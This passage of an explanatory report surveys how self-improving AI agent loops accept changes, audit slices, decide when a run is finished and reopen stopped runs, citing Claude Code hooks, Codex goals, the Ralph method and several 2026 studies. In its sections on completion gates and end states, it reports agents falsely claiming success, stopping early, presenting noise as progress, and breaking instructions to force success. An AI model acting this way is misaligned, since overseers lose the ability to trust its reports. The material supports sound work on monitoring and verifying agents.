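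*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that allows for all these histories. It tells the agent which candidate won, if any, but withholds the scores. It also divides a fixed error budget among every comparison that could have arisen. In an experiment on classifying forest cover, a language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the loop reused the same 2,000 test cases. Over 30 runs, a rule that kept the best score accepted 75 changes that brought no improvement on separate data, nearly a fifth of its total. REUSE accepted no such changes. But both rules reached the same final improvement of about 7.0 points, so the false acceptances did little lasting damage to the average.

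Stricter acceptance rules can also slow progress. With 16 test items, Hu and Tang found that using a standard significance test gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of improvement on a question-classification task, compared with simply keeping the best score. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark of self-improving science agents, calculates the tradeoff for a test with only two tasks. Suppose a useless candidate has a 10 percent chance of improving each task and a 10 percent chance of worsening it. A rule that accepts any net gain passes this candidate 17 percent of the time, while requiring improvement on both tasks reduces that to 1 percent. But the stricter rule also reduces the pass rate of a useful candidate, with a 50 percent chance of improving each task and a 10 percent chance of worsening it, from 65 to 25 percent. Because no threshold on such a small test reliably separates useful candidates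 from useless ones, the hydrology group would gain more from extra test years than from a stricter rule.

### False alarms across slices

An audit by slices can also condemn a good candidate. Suppose the auditor tests 14 independent slices, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the candidate harms none of them, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51.

For the forty river basins, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87 percent, with an average of two false alarms. Neighbouring basins share weather, so their results are not independent and the true chance will differ. Still, a loop that demotes a candidate whenever any slice looks worse would discard many harmless candidates.

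An auditor who looks for slices after seeing the results is more likely to be misled by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) examined where Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on a benchmark of long documents. Of 34 properties of the questions, 20 were associated with a difference of at least ten percentage points in the error rate. Only one of these differences passed an ordinary significance test, and it no longer passed after a correction for the number of properties tested. On separate questions, that difference shrank from 36 points to 5.

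Repantis and colleagues choose the list of properties before looking at the errors, then confirm any finding on separate data. A control loop can do the same by writing the slices into the contract and holding back some years of river data for confirmation. Srinivasan and Paragiri do not say whether they chose their groupings before or after seeing the candidates. The boreal loss is large enough that the order may not matter, but it would matter for a smaller loss.

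When the auditor tests many slices at once, the threshold for each slice should be stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 14 slices and an overall rate of 5 percent, each slice needs a p-value (the probability of seeing a loss this large by chance) below 0.36 percent. A slice must then fall about 2.7 standard errors below the baseline instead of 1.6.

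The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to demographic groups, is less strict than Bonferroni's correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold equal to its rank times the permitted share, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then flags every slice up to the last p-value that is at or below its threshold. If the two smallest p-values among 14 slices are 0.001 and 0.012 and the permitted share is 10 percent, the procedure flags both slices as harmed. Bonferroni's correction at the same 10 percent would flag only the slice with 0.001.

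A statistically significant loss can still be too small to matter. With enough data, an auditor could show that a basin's score fell by 0.0001. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a group's disparity exceeds a set tolerance rather than zero. The river contract could likewise state that no flood-prone basin's score may fall by more than 0.01.

All these precautions make it easier to miss real harm. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10 percent of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it 80 percent of the time. So even if an audit of this size finds no harm, the candidate may still have damaged a slice.

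Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate the task of flagging groups as harmed from that of certifying them as safe. They audited 58 demographic groups in data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and allowed 10 percent of their flags to be false on average. To certify groups as safe, they require all the bounds to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag.

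The same reasoning applies to demotion, but the harm from a false alarm depends on the result that replaces the demoted one. In the fire study, demoting the aggressive candidate worsened the global score by only 0.0007, so even a fairly weak suspicion would have justified it. When the replacement is much worse, the auditor should first retest the suspect slice on fresh data.

### Carrying out a demotion

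The simplest loops avoid most of the difficulty by deciding whether to keep each change as soon as they have tested it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs an experiment of about five minutes and reads one metric. The agent keeps the change if the metric improved and otherwise restores the previous version. An audit may find a problem hours later, when restoring the version before the flawed change would also undo every later change. A loop with later audits therefore needs to store every accepted candidate with its parent (the candidate the agent started from), code, settings, data version and results by slice.

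A demotion also needs a written reason. A useful entry includes the slice, the size of the loss, the tolerance and the data, so that a person can later overturn a false alarm. The record can also keep the agent from proposing the same thing again, much as Park and Choi's written rejections do. But a detailed reason also reveals how the hidden test works. If the agent learns that its formula lost 0.086 in boreal forest, it can tune the next one to those regions, which makes the test less independent. One solution is to keep the full reason in the log and give the agent only the part it needs. Another is to reserve a second set of test data for the final decision.

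The fallback should be the best earlier candidate that passes the audit, or the baseline if none does. Taking the next-highest score is risky because similar candidates often share a fault. Some rejected candidates may also be worth retesting, since they lost to a candidate whose score was too high. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but they found little sign that it does much harm. The final gain did not rise in the one setting where they drew new test items every round, which prevents an inflated score from persisting, so retesting the closest runners-up is probably enough.

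Later work often rests on the demoted result. *PEAR* (2026) notes that under a rule that keeps every improvement, each accepted candidate also becomes the reference for the search that follows. In a four-day run of *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents train language models, all the leading models descended from one choice of training data made in the first hour. The agents had dropped two lines of models trained on other data because they scored lower. Nothing suggests that the choice was bad, but if an audit had found it flawed on the last day, only the two discarded lines would have remained to fall back on.

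Suppose the hydrology agent accepts a new snowmelt equation and builds six further changes on it before the audit finds that the equation ruins the model's predictions for three basins. The loop could discard all six changes, which is safe but wasteful. It could audit the latest version, since a later change may have repaired the damage. Or it could apply the six changes to the fallback and test them again, which takes the most work but keeps useful changes unrelated to snow. A sensible default is to suspend the accepted status of every change built on the equation until that change passes its own audit. Srinivasan and Paragiri report no case of this kind.

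### Would a better score make the audit unnecessary?

If boreal forest matters, the researchers could put it into the score. With a worst-slice constraint, the agent would maximise the average on condition that no protected slice loses more than, say, 0.01. It would then choose B over A in the ten basins, and the gentler formula in the fire task, without any judge. For harms that people can name and measure in advance, a constraint is better than a judge because it takes little compute, is repeatable, and doesn't depend on how a language model interprets the evidence.

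The constraint still needs a tolerance and enough data. If the rule allowed no loss, a candidate that changed nothing would pass only if it avoided a chance loss in all 14 slices. With even odds in each, this happens once in 16,384 tests. Maximising the worst slice directly has a related flaw, because the lowest of 14 equally noisy slices will on average appear about 1.7 standard errors worse than it is. The agent would therefore spend much of its effort responding to noise.

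*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related rule for agents that modify their own harness. A change must bring enough improvement on tasks the agent used to fail, and it must not alter results on tasks the agent used to pass by more than a set average amount. If the agent passes 80 percent of tasks and the permitted average change on those is 0.05, the repairs must add more than 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the overall score to outweigh the largest permitted loss. If each task is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent must fix more than a fifth of its failures in one step.

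As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to repair, and eventually the rule can accept no more candidates. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted ones, allows further progress. But their limit on change is an average over the previously successful tasks, so the rule can miss concentrated damage, just as the original score can. A loss of 0.09 confined to a fifth of those tasks adds only 0.018 to the average.

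Sometimes no candidate satisfies every constraint. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, note that a good predictor for one group may be very poor for another, so a learner may have to look beyond the existing predictors for one that serves both. *SoL-Pi* keeps every candidate that passes its checks and that no other candidate beats on all the declared measures. If each of the ten basins were such a measure, both A and B would survive, and someone would still have to choose between them. Under a strict constraint, the agent would return to the baseline without learning why its candidates failed. The audit's record of which basins were helped and which were harmed could help the agent find a better equation.

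A constraint also protects only the slices that someone listed, and it doesn't check how a candidate got its score. For example, adding a table of corrections for each basin to the formula would raise both the average score and the worst slice's score, but only an auditor that inspects the formula would reject it.

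## What should count as a finished run?

A program can check whether some tasks are finished, for example whether a refund has reached the right customer or a file contains forecasts for all forty basins. The contract for such a task can list the conditions, and the run is finished once they all hold. Other tasks are open-ended searches, such as finding a better flow equation. A test can show that one equation beats another but not that it is the best possible, so the contract has to state how much searching is enough.

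Most research questions have no known best score to compare a result against, but a few do. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had an agent develop controllers for two spacecraft problems where a conventional solver can compute the best achievable score.

In either case, the contract should specify what counts as proof. *OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the contract into six fields: the goal, the permitted tools, the metrics, the admissible evidence, the verification method and the budget. The evidence field limits proof to sources such as logs and output files, so the agent cannot prove it has finished just by saying so.

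### Stopping rules for a search

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent that stalls ends only its current session, and the search continues in new sessions until it has used the run's budget. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) also has the agent use its whole budget by default. The agent may stop early for a few listed reasons, such as reaching the human's target, but not because its best result has stalled or is noisy.

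This rule prevents the agent from giving up too soon, but it wastes compute when there is nothing left to find. It also reveals little about the result. As *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) notes for agents that search stored records, a query that exhausts its budget may still have a correct answer, and an agent may be wrong when it judges that it has enough evidence. Some systems still rely on the agent's judgment. In the autonomous mode of *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), research ends when the planning agent proposes no further steps, or after 20 rounds by default.

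Telling an agent its budget can also change its behaviour. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models that knew their budget answered at the deadline, wherever it fell. When the prompt included a stopping rule, they followed the evidence only partly. When the experimenters enforced the rule, the models stopped at the same point under both budgets. But several models answered at least as many questions correctly with a stated budget, so stopping based on the evidence did not always improve the answers.

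Another rule is to stop when new candidates bring no gain beyond noise. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) tests a version in which the search's own trials set the bar that a candidate must clear. With GPT-4.1, the bar soon rose above the best result so far, and the search stopped after 8 or 9 trials instead of 103. This cut the cost from about $1.80 to $0.10. The confidence intervals for the results on new data overlapped with those of the full search, but that doesn't show that the results were equally good.

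The same experiment included a budget that grew with each certified discovery. This rule saved no trials, since all three runs used the full 103. In each run, one candidate triggered a budget increase and then failed the final re-check. A loop that extends the search when it accepts a candidate should therefore audit that candidate first.

A series of failures can also be weak evidence that no improvements remain. If each new candidate has a 5 percent chance of being a real improvement, ten consecutive failures will occur 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and it takes 59 to bring the probability below 5 percent. This calculation assumes that the candidates are independent attempts. Testing 59 versions of one snowmelt equation provides little evidence about equations that treat soil differently.

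For this reason, some loops also require a list of directions tried. Jain and Linares's agent must label each experiment with the part of the search space it explores. The system accepts the agent's request to stop only if it has met the target or run six experiments across four of these parts. But the agent supplies the labels, so an auditor should compare them with the changes to the code. *PerovAgent* (2026), a system that designs molecules for nanocrystals, lets the agent stop when its budget is nearly used up or when several rounds of refining the best designs have failed. If parts of the search space remain underexplored, evidence for the agent's current hypothesis is not enough reason to stop.

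These rules work best together. The river contract could set a maximum number of hours, define the smallest gain that counts, and list the kinds of equation the agent must try before it may stop early.

### Keeping the baseline

A search can finish properly without finding an improvement. In one run of the fire study, Srinivasan and Paragiri's loop rejected a state that looked finished, made the agent try combinations it had skipped, and then certified an outcome that kept the baseline. In another run, the loop did not let the agent stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline.

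If a run had to produce an improvement to count as finished, an agent that found no real improvement could end its run only by presenting noise as progress or finding a shortcut. Accepting the baseline as a finished result removes that pressure and gives the hydrology group a useful answer, which is to keep the current model for now.

But an agent that barely searched would also end with the baseline. The record should therefore show which directions the agent tried, what each one produced and how small a gain the test could detect. If the test can't reliably detect gains below 0.01, the run supports only the claim that no tested candidate appeared to improve the score by much more than that.

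### A certificate for finishing

For tasks with a checkable answer, the loop can require evidence for every part of that answer. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. It works in five steps.

1. The contract lists the answers that the task requires. For each, it states which customer, item or period the evidence must concern, how many pieces of evidence are needed, and which calculations the agent may use. The agent does not write the contract during the run.
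2. A ledger stores a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records whether the call succeeded, what the value refers to and where it came from. It also contains hashes, short codes that reveal whether someone has changed the underlying data.
3. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate. For each required answer, the certificate gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them. It also contains codes that tie it to this task and this ledger.
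4. A program checks the certificate against the contract and the ledger. If every receipt is valid and concerns the right subject, the program repeats the calculation.
5. The program returns "complete" if every check passes. Otherwise it returns "continue" with the reasons, and it also returns "continue" if the program itself fails.

Suppose the task is to report how much a shop refunded to customer 4417 in March. The contract requires one total, the sum of three receipts for that customer and month. The agent claims 240 and cites receipts for 100, 90 and 50. The receipts are valid and the program also gets 240 when it adds them, so the run is complete.

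Suppose the receipt for 50 belongs to customer 4471 instead of 4417. The sum is still 240, so a judge that checks only the arithmetic would accept it. Liu's verifier compares the customer on each receipt with the one in the contract and returns "continue" before checking the sum. The agent then has to find the missing refund. If the contract had not fixed the number of receipts, the agent could drop the wrong receipt and claim 190, and the certificate would pass even if customer 4417 had received a third refund that the agent never found.

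### The two experiments

Liu first tested the verifier on recorded snapshots of runs. The test set had 36 synthetic tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. Each task appeared once with proper evidence and once with each of eight planted faults, which gave 36 clean and 288 faulty snapshots. The faults included a missing answer, evidence about the wrong subject and a citation of a nonexistent receipt.

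Liu's verifier wrongly marked none of the 288 snapshots as complete. The main comparison was the core of an existing termination critic, which wrongly marked 252 as complete and classified the other 36 as stuck. This was a weak baseline, since a rule that accepted the agent's completion signal also wrongly marked 252 as complete. The critic core classified every snapshot through shortcuts in its code, without calling a model.

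A judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash that read the full trace wrongly accepted 56 of the 288 faulty snapshots as complete. It also rejected 18 of the 36 clean ones, while the verifier rejected none of them. More context made the judge more cautious, but it still could not reliably separate supported answers from unsupported ones.

In the live study, models worked through new tasks under four stopping policies. Each task had two starting points, one with sufficient evidence already collected and one with evidence missing. The main analysis covers 22 tasks with three runs per starting point, so each policy had 66 runs from each starting point. The controller in this comparison is the critic core inside its original control program.

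| Policy | Premature stops when evidence was missing (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | False refusals when evidence was sufficient (of 66) | Mean decision turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic core | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Full-trace judge | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

Liu's verifier had a small advantage over the controller in supported completions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 9 percentage points. It left 35 of 132 runs without a supported completion, compared with 40 for the controller. The verifier mainly changed how runs failed. The controller stopped prematurely in 40 runs, while the verifier never did. The verifier's unfinished runs probably used up their budget of four decisions and three additional tool calls.

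Compared with the controller, the method added an average of 0.90 decision turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per run. Agents that it sent back to work recovered missing evidence in 18 of the 66 incomplete runs, and 17 of those 18 then reached a supported answer.

The perfect scores need some caution. Liu chose faults that match the verifier's checks and planted them in equal numbers, so the results don't show how often the method would help in ordinary use. Three types of fault absent from the first experiment also produced no premature stops in 18 runs, but Liu designed those too. Planted faults do have the advantage that the correct verdict is known. *CANDID* (2026), which adds a completion gate to agents that operate a desktop, could only compare the gate's decisions with whether the task eventually succeeded, because its benchmark does not label individual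 decisions.

A certificate shows that the record supports the answer, but the answer can still be false. If the payment database lists a refund that the bank later reversed, the sum will replay correctly and still be wrong. The same happens if the software that writes the ledger generates a consistent set of fake receipts. The method is also limited to calculations that the contract can list, so it can't determine whether a new flow equation makes physical sense.

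### Other completion gates

Some tasks can't be reduced to values and receipts. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) instead has a model translate the goal into a sequence of stages, each with an executable test. The system may record "done" only after every test on the path has run and passed. Otherwise it ends in what Deng calls an honest stall.

Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion and with StateFlow, a controller that also divides work into stages but does not require the tests to pass. Each system made 1,050 attempts at coding tasks. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95 percent of its attempts, compared with 8.10 percent for Reflexion and 25.05 percent for StateFlow.

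Most of that difference comes from runs that Goal-Autopilot never started. In 866 of its 928 stalls, an initial audit rejected the plan before the agent did any work. For a user, a fairer measure is the share of success reports that were false. The gate still helps by that measure, but far less than the 0.95 percent figure suggests. About 11 percent of Goal-Autopilot's success reports were false, compared with nearly half for the other two.

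The drawback was that Goal-Autopilot solved no issues in 750 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with ten minutes for each attempt. StateFlow succeeded in 293 of its 1,050 attempts across all tasks. Deng argues that an unattended system should stall rather than produce a wrong patch, because a person can pick up a stalled task later. That is reasonable when a patch would go straight into use, but less so when a person will review it first.

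*Getting Better at Working With You* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that turns a user's past corrections into rules with checks that later runs must pass before they may end. The complaint "you left debug files again" could become one such rule. In a diagnostic test on 29 preference checks, agents complied with 54.0 percent when the relevant rules were only in the prompt and 70.1 percent when a check enforced them. On new tasks similar to those that produced the corrections, TRACE reduced violations from 100 to 37.6 percent. Some violations remain because TRACE limits retries, then lets the run end and logs the violation. An external loop should give such a run a different final status from one that passed.

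*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents iCORE, which tracks every piece of required work when several agents share a task. It accepts a run only if validated work covers all the required items and nothing still in progress could change the result. Removing an item also requires valid evidence, so an agent can't simply delete a difficult one to finish the run.

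In a small test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, feedback from the audit raised iCORE's score for required work to 0.67, from 0.36 for a version that recorded the same information but did not intervene. The best of four simpler systems scored 0.50. The comparison between the two iCORE versions used 18 pairs of runs, and Zhang and colleagues call this part a stress test in which the model selects among given candidates.

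### End states besides success

If a gate can only return "complete" or "continue", an agent given an impossible task will continue until its budget runs out, unless it finds a way to cheat. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that agents on such tasks may report the problem or break their instructions to force a success. Liu treats "stuck" as a separate decision because a failed certificate doesn't prove that the agent can't recover.

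A loop for the river model could use these end states.

| End state | What the record must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Every condition in the contract holds | The new model passed in all forty basins |
| Baseline kept | The required search found no gain beyond noise | None of the listed kinds of equation helped |
| Blocked | A specific obstacle that may clear later | The server with the gauge data is offline |
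| Impossible | A constraint that rules out every permitted route | The contract demands a test on data it prohibits |
| Needs a person | A missing permission or an unsettled choice | Eight basins improve and two get worse |
| Budget spent | Which conditions remain unmet | Nine basins are still untested |

A run's status determines what the loop does next. The loop can restart a blocked run once the server is back, but restarting an impossible one would waste another night. If a run needs a person, the loop should ask a specific question. The manager in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, can request missing information or authorization.

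These end states also give the agent new ways to quit early, so a report of "impossible" needs evidence, just as a report of "complete" does. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, sets a suitable standard. Its designers decide whether a task is feasible before any agent attempts it, based on the available permissions, information, resources and acceptable alternatives. A weak agent's failure does not make a task infeasible, and a blocked task needs an explicit explanation of the constraint. The benchmark's "safe" label does not by itself establish that the work was completed, because it also covers permitted stops.

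*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses a less demanding method to create impossible tasks. It collects successful runs by various agents and removes the tools that every run used. None of the observed solutions will then work, but another agent might find a new one.

An operator can test a loop's judgement with pairs of possible and impossible tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) has 96 such pairs in a retail setting. In one impossible task, the customer wants to exchange an item that is missing from the order. The agent should name the obstacle and leave the database unchanged. Each pair needs a possible task because an agent that always gives up would otherwise get a perfect score.

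*AgentAbstain* (2026) includes legitimate tasks that become infeasible, unjustified or harmful partway through. The loop therefore needs a way to end the run at any stage, not just a feasibility check at the start.

### When the contract is wrong

Every completion gate depends on its contract. In an early test with a weaker model, Deng found three false successes, in which the agent passed the tests and reported success without meeting the original goal. All three were caused by mistakes in translating the goal into tests. In one, the goal asked for a file called hello.py, but the tests looked for hellopy.py. In another, the goal required a program to reject several kinds of unsafe file path, but the translation reduced them to a single error check.

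Deng then added a short program that compares the goal with the tests before the run starts, looking for missing file names and requirements. It caught all three errors, but it also blocked some plans that would have worked. Because the program only matches words, it cannot detect a test that mentions the right requirement but measures the wrong thing. The hydrology group could look for that error by running the tests on one result that should pass and several that should fail, such as an old forecast file with a new date.

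A contract can also be too strict, as the fire study's may have been because it left out causes such as lightning. The agent may then report that the contract seems to rule out a solution, but it shouldn't be able to relax the contract. Jain and Linares follow this principle by letting their agent change only the settings it was given and requiring a person to add new ones.

If the group does change the contract, it should save the new version and audit earlier candidates again. A result that passed the old tests may fail the new ones, and a rejected equation may become acceptable once the agent is allowed to use snow-depth data. The old run keeps its status under the old contract and needs a separate verdict under the new one.

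## How does a loop reopen a run the agent has ended?

How a loop reopens a run depends on whether the agent's program is still running. If the agent has gone idle, its program is waiting for input, so the loop can continue the run by sending a new message. If the program has exited, it can't receive a message, so the loop has to restore the old session or start a new agent.

### The monitor in the fire study

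In the fire study, Srinivasan and Paragiri found that the most common stall was an agent going idle as if it had finished. Their monitor could restart such an agent because it had launched the agent and owned its terminal. A monitor that only read log files might detect the early stop, but it would have no reliable way to act on it.

In the overnight run on forty river basins, the agent may go idle while a calibration is still running. The monitor waits for the result files to stabilize because a judge that checked them too soon would treat the unfinished basins as missing. If the judge then advises that the contract is unmet, the monitor writes its instructions to a file and points the agent to it. This prevents the agent from acting on half of a long message and leaves a record of the instructions. The agent resumes work, and the run stays open no matter how many final reports the agent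 writes.

The monitor's message comes some time after the agent's report, because the files have to stop changing and the judge has to answer first. If the agent's program shuts down in that interval, the message arrives too late. Srinivasan and Paragiri say that this can leave a run scientifically complete but uncertified, and they count such runs separately from certified ones.

After an uncertified run, the hydrology group finds a model and a confident report in the folder, just as it would after a certified run, but the loop never confirmed that the contract was met. The monitor could reduce this problem by checking whether the agent has started a new turn after each message and launching a replacement if it has not. It could also finish the audit without the agent, because only further work requires a live session, and inspecting saved files does not.

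### Two blocked stops

Without the loop, the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. The loop blocked such a stop in two runs. In one, the agent went on to keep the baseline, and in the other, it had tried to stop at a candidate within noise of the baseline.

Srinivasan and Paragiri take the first run as evidence that the loop can force more search without manufacturing a result. That seems fair, but neither run shows that reopening led to a better formula. The extra search in the first run ended with the model they already had, and they do not report what it found in the second. The two runs show that a loop can prevent an agent from stopping, but not how often the extra search is worth the compute.

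### The same context or a fresh agent

A loop can continue the old conversation or start a fresh agent from a written handover. The choice determines what information the agent still has when it resumes.

| | Same context | Fresh agent with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | The conversation, including decisions nobody wrote down | Files, saved results and the contents of the handover |
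| What it loses | Free space in the context window | Everything that nobody wrote down |
| Typical fault | An early mistake influences all later work | The agent repeats work or reverses a sound decision |
| After the program exits | Works only if the harness can restore the session | Works as long as the files survive |

Suppose the agent concluded early on that one gauge reports water levels in feet. If the loop continues the same conversation, the agent can still use that conclusion at basin 30. A fresh agent may treat the readings as metres if its handover omits the unit. But if the gauge actually reports metres, continuing the conversation keeps the error in context, and a fresh agent has a chance to avoid it.

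Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, describes the same tradeoff from experience with Claude Code. A plugin that continued the session carried bad assumptions forward. A script that started a new session each time gave the model only what was on disk, so it needed a progress file to record decisions. Wojcik also found that a crowded context made the model worse at following instructions. This is one developer's experience, without measurements.

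A reasonable default is to continue the same conversation when the agent has plenty of context left and the remaining work is clear. Starting a fresh agent makes more sense when the context window is nearly full, or when the auditor has rejected the same mistake twice. The default may change with the model. Anthropic built context resets for Sonnet 4.5, then found them unnecessary with Opus 4.5.

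### The Ralph method

The Ralph method gives the agent a fresh context on every pass. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published it in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*, according to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*. Its purest form, as Huntley explains in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, is a single line of shell code that feeds a prompt file to a coding agent and repeats this each time the agent exits. The line doesn't check whether the work is finished, so an agent that stops ends only the current pass.

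Each pass starts with an empty context. The agent loads the specifications and a prioritised plan, picks the most important item, and works only on that. Huntley puts the usable context window at about 170,000 tokens and finds that results get worse as it fills, so he accepts the waste of reloading the same files on every pass.

After a change, the agent runs the tests for the affected code. If they pass, it updates the plan and commits the code. Huntley calls such tests "back pressure" because they reject bad code before the next pass can build on it. He also has the agent write down why each test exists and how to run the project, since later passes won't have the agent's earlier reasoning.

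Huntley used the method to build a programming language called CURSED, and he reports several failures. The agent sometimes searched the code, missed a function that already existed and wrote it again. It also tended to write placeholders instead of full implementations. Some mornings he found code that did not compile, and had to decide whether to restore an earlier version or write new prompts to fix it. Many times, he threw out the plan and had the agent write a new one.

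More passes do not correct a bad specification. Huntley's own specification gave one keyword two conflicting definitions, and he did not notice for a month. The loop can also run for too long. According to HumanLayer, Huntley calls this "overbaking", and a loop left running may add strange features such as post-quantum cryptography.

Ralph doesn't let the agent decide when the run ends, but it doesn't give that decision to an auditor either. Huntley himself watches the output, adjusts the prompts and decides when to stop. In the river task, the method would help if the agent quit after twelve basins, because on the next pass it would find the other twenty-eight in the plan. It would help less if the agent had marked nine untested basins as done. In his planning prompt, Huntley warns that the plan may be wrong and tells the agent to compare it with the code, but the agent still does that check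 itself.

### Stop hooks and /goal in Claude Code

Claude Code can reopen a run from within its own session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Stop hook runs whenever the main agent finishes responding, unless the user interrupted it or an API error ended the turn. The hook can block the stop and give the agent a reason to continue. The reopened run then continues in the same context.

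The hook also receives a field that shows whether the agent is already continuing because of an earlier block, so the script can avoid blocking forever on a condition the agent can't meet. Another field lists background tasks, which lets the script distinguish a finished session from one that is waiting for a task such as a calibration. Claude Code also passes the agent's final message directly, because the transcript file may not contain it yet when the hook runs.

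The /goal command offers similar control without a script. The user types a condition, such as "the test script passes for all forty basins", and the agent starts working towards it. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts, according to Anthropic.

- **Not yet met:** the agent starts another turn, with the evaluator's reason as guidance.
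- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason.

The evaluator is therefore a separate model that decides whether the session continues. It cannot run commands or open files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation.

If a subagent or a background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code skips the evaluation. It checks the condition after the next turn that ends with no background work running. When background work has delayed the evaluation for 30 minutes, Claude Code asks the agent to inspect the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. By default, the next check-in comes an hour later, and then every two hours. In an interactive session, Claude Code starts at most three check-ins while the agent is idle, then waits for the user. If the agent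 goes idle at midnight while a long calibration runs, the third check-in would come at about 3:30 a.m.

### When progress stops

Claude Code guards against endless reopening. Under /goal, it returns control to the user if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. The goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt. By default, Stop hooks can make the agent continue eight times in a row before Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn. The count resets each time the agent calls a tool.

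These safeguards catch an agent that only writes messages, but they can miss one that keeps using tools without making progress. Rerunning the same failed test before each attempt to stop counts as using a tool, so an agent that does this could continue until it hits some other limit.

Users can add a limit to the goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns", and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends such explicit caps. The agent then reports its progress towards the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. Because the limit is part of the condition, Claude Code may record a run that reaches it as "achieved" even if no basin has passed. A separate monitor could count the turns and record that the run reached its turn limit.

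An unattended session can also stop because of a technical failure. Running out of credit, for example, clears the goal. In recent versions of Claude Code, an interactive session retries up to three times after a temporary fault such as an overloaded server, then pauses. A process outside the session could resume the run when the server recovers. When a session resumes, Claude Code restores an unfinished goal but resets its turn count, timer and token baseline, so enforcing a cap on the whole run requires recording the totals outside the session.

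### Goals in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a /goal command. It arrived in version 0.128.0 of the command-line tool on 30 April 2026 (Vaughan, *Codex CLI /goal Workflows*, 2026) and was on by default by July (Vaughan, *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, 2026). A goal ends when the agent meets all the criteria. Codex pauses and notifies the user if it hits a blocker, and it saves its state and stops when the token budget runs out. The state persists across sessions, so the user can close the terminal and resume the goal later.

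Codex appears to leave the completion decision to the agent. OpenAI's *Prompting* guide says that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. *Codex /goal Implementation*, erbanku's third-party account of the command, reports that the working model has a tool for marking a goal complete. The model cannot pause or resume the goal, because the surrounding system controls those steps.

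If that account is still accurate, Codex can keep an agent going after an ordinary turn ends, but it does not reject a false claim that the goal is met. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* advises users to supply a source of evidence, such as tests or a benchmark. The agent can check its work against these, but an operator who wants independent verification still has to connect an auditor.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

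A loop that refuses every premature stop may still fail to get the work done. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, examined this with PushBench, a benchmark of tasks that require a set number of valid items. If *D* is the set of distinct items the agent has submitted, and *V*(*x*) is 1 when the verifier accepts item *x*, a run is complete once

|{*x* ∈ *D* : *V*(*x*) = 1}| ≥ *N*,

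where *N* is the target. An agent that makes 60 submissions, of which 15 are duplicates and 5 are invalid, has 40 valid items. If the target is 50, the run is unfinished, even though the agent has made more than 50 submissions.

The benchmark compares three types of controllers, which are the programs that carry out the agent's actions and control whether it can stop. The standard controller lets the agent stop at any time. The gated controller keeps the run going until the verified count reaches the target. The tracking controllers also prevent early stops, and they keep a record of progress that they use to redirect the agent.

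In the 36 retrieval tasks, agents had 30 to 180 steps to find between 10 and 100 matching items in the code of three open-source projects. The tracking controller removed duplicate submissions and moved on to the next page of results when the agent repeated a search.

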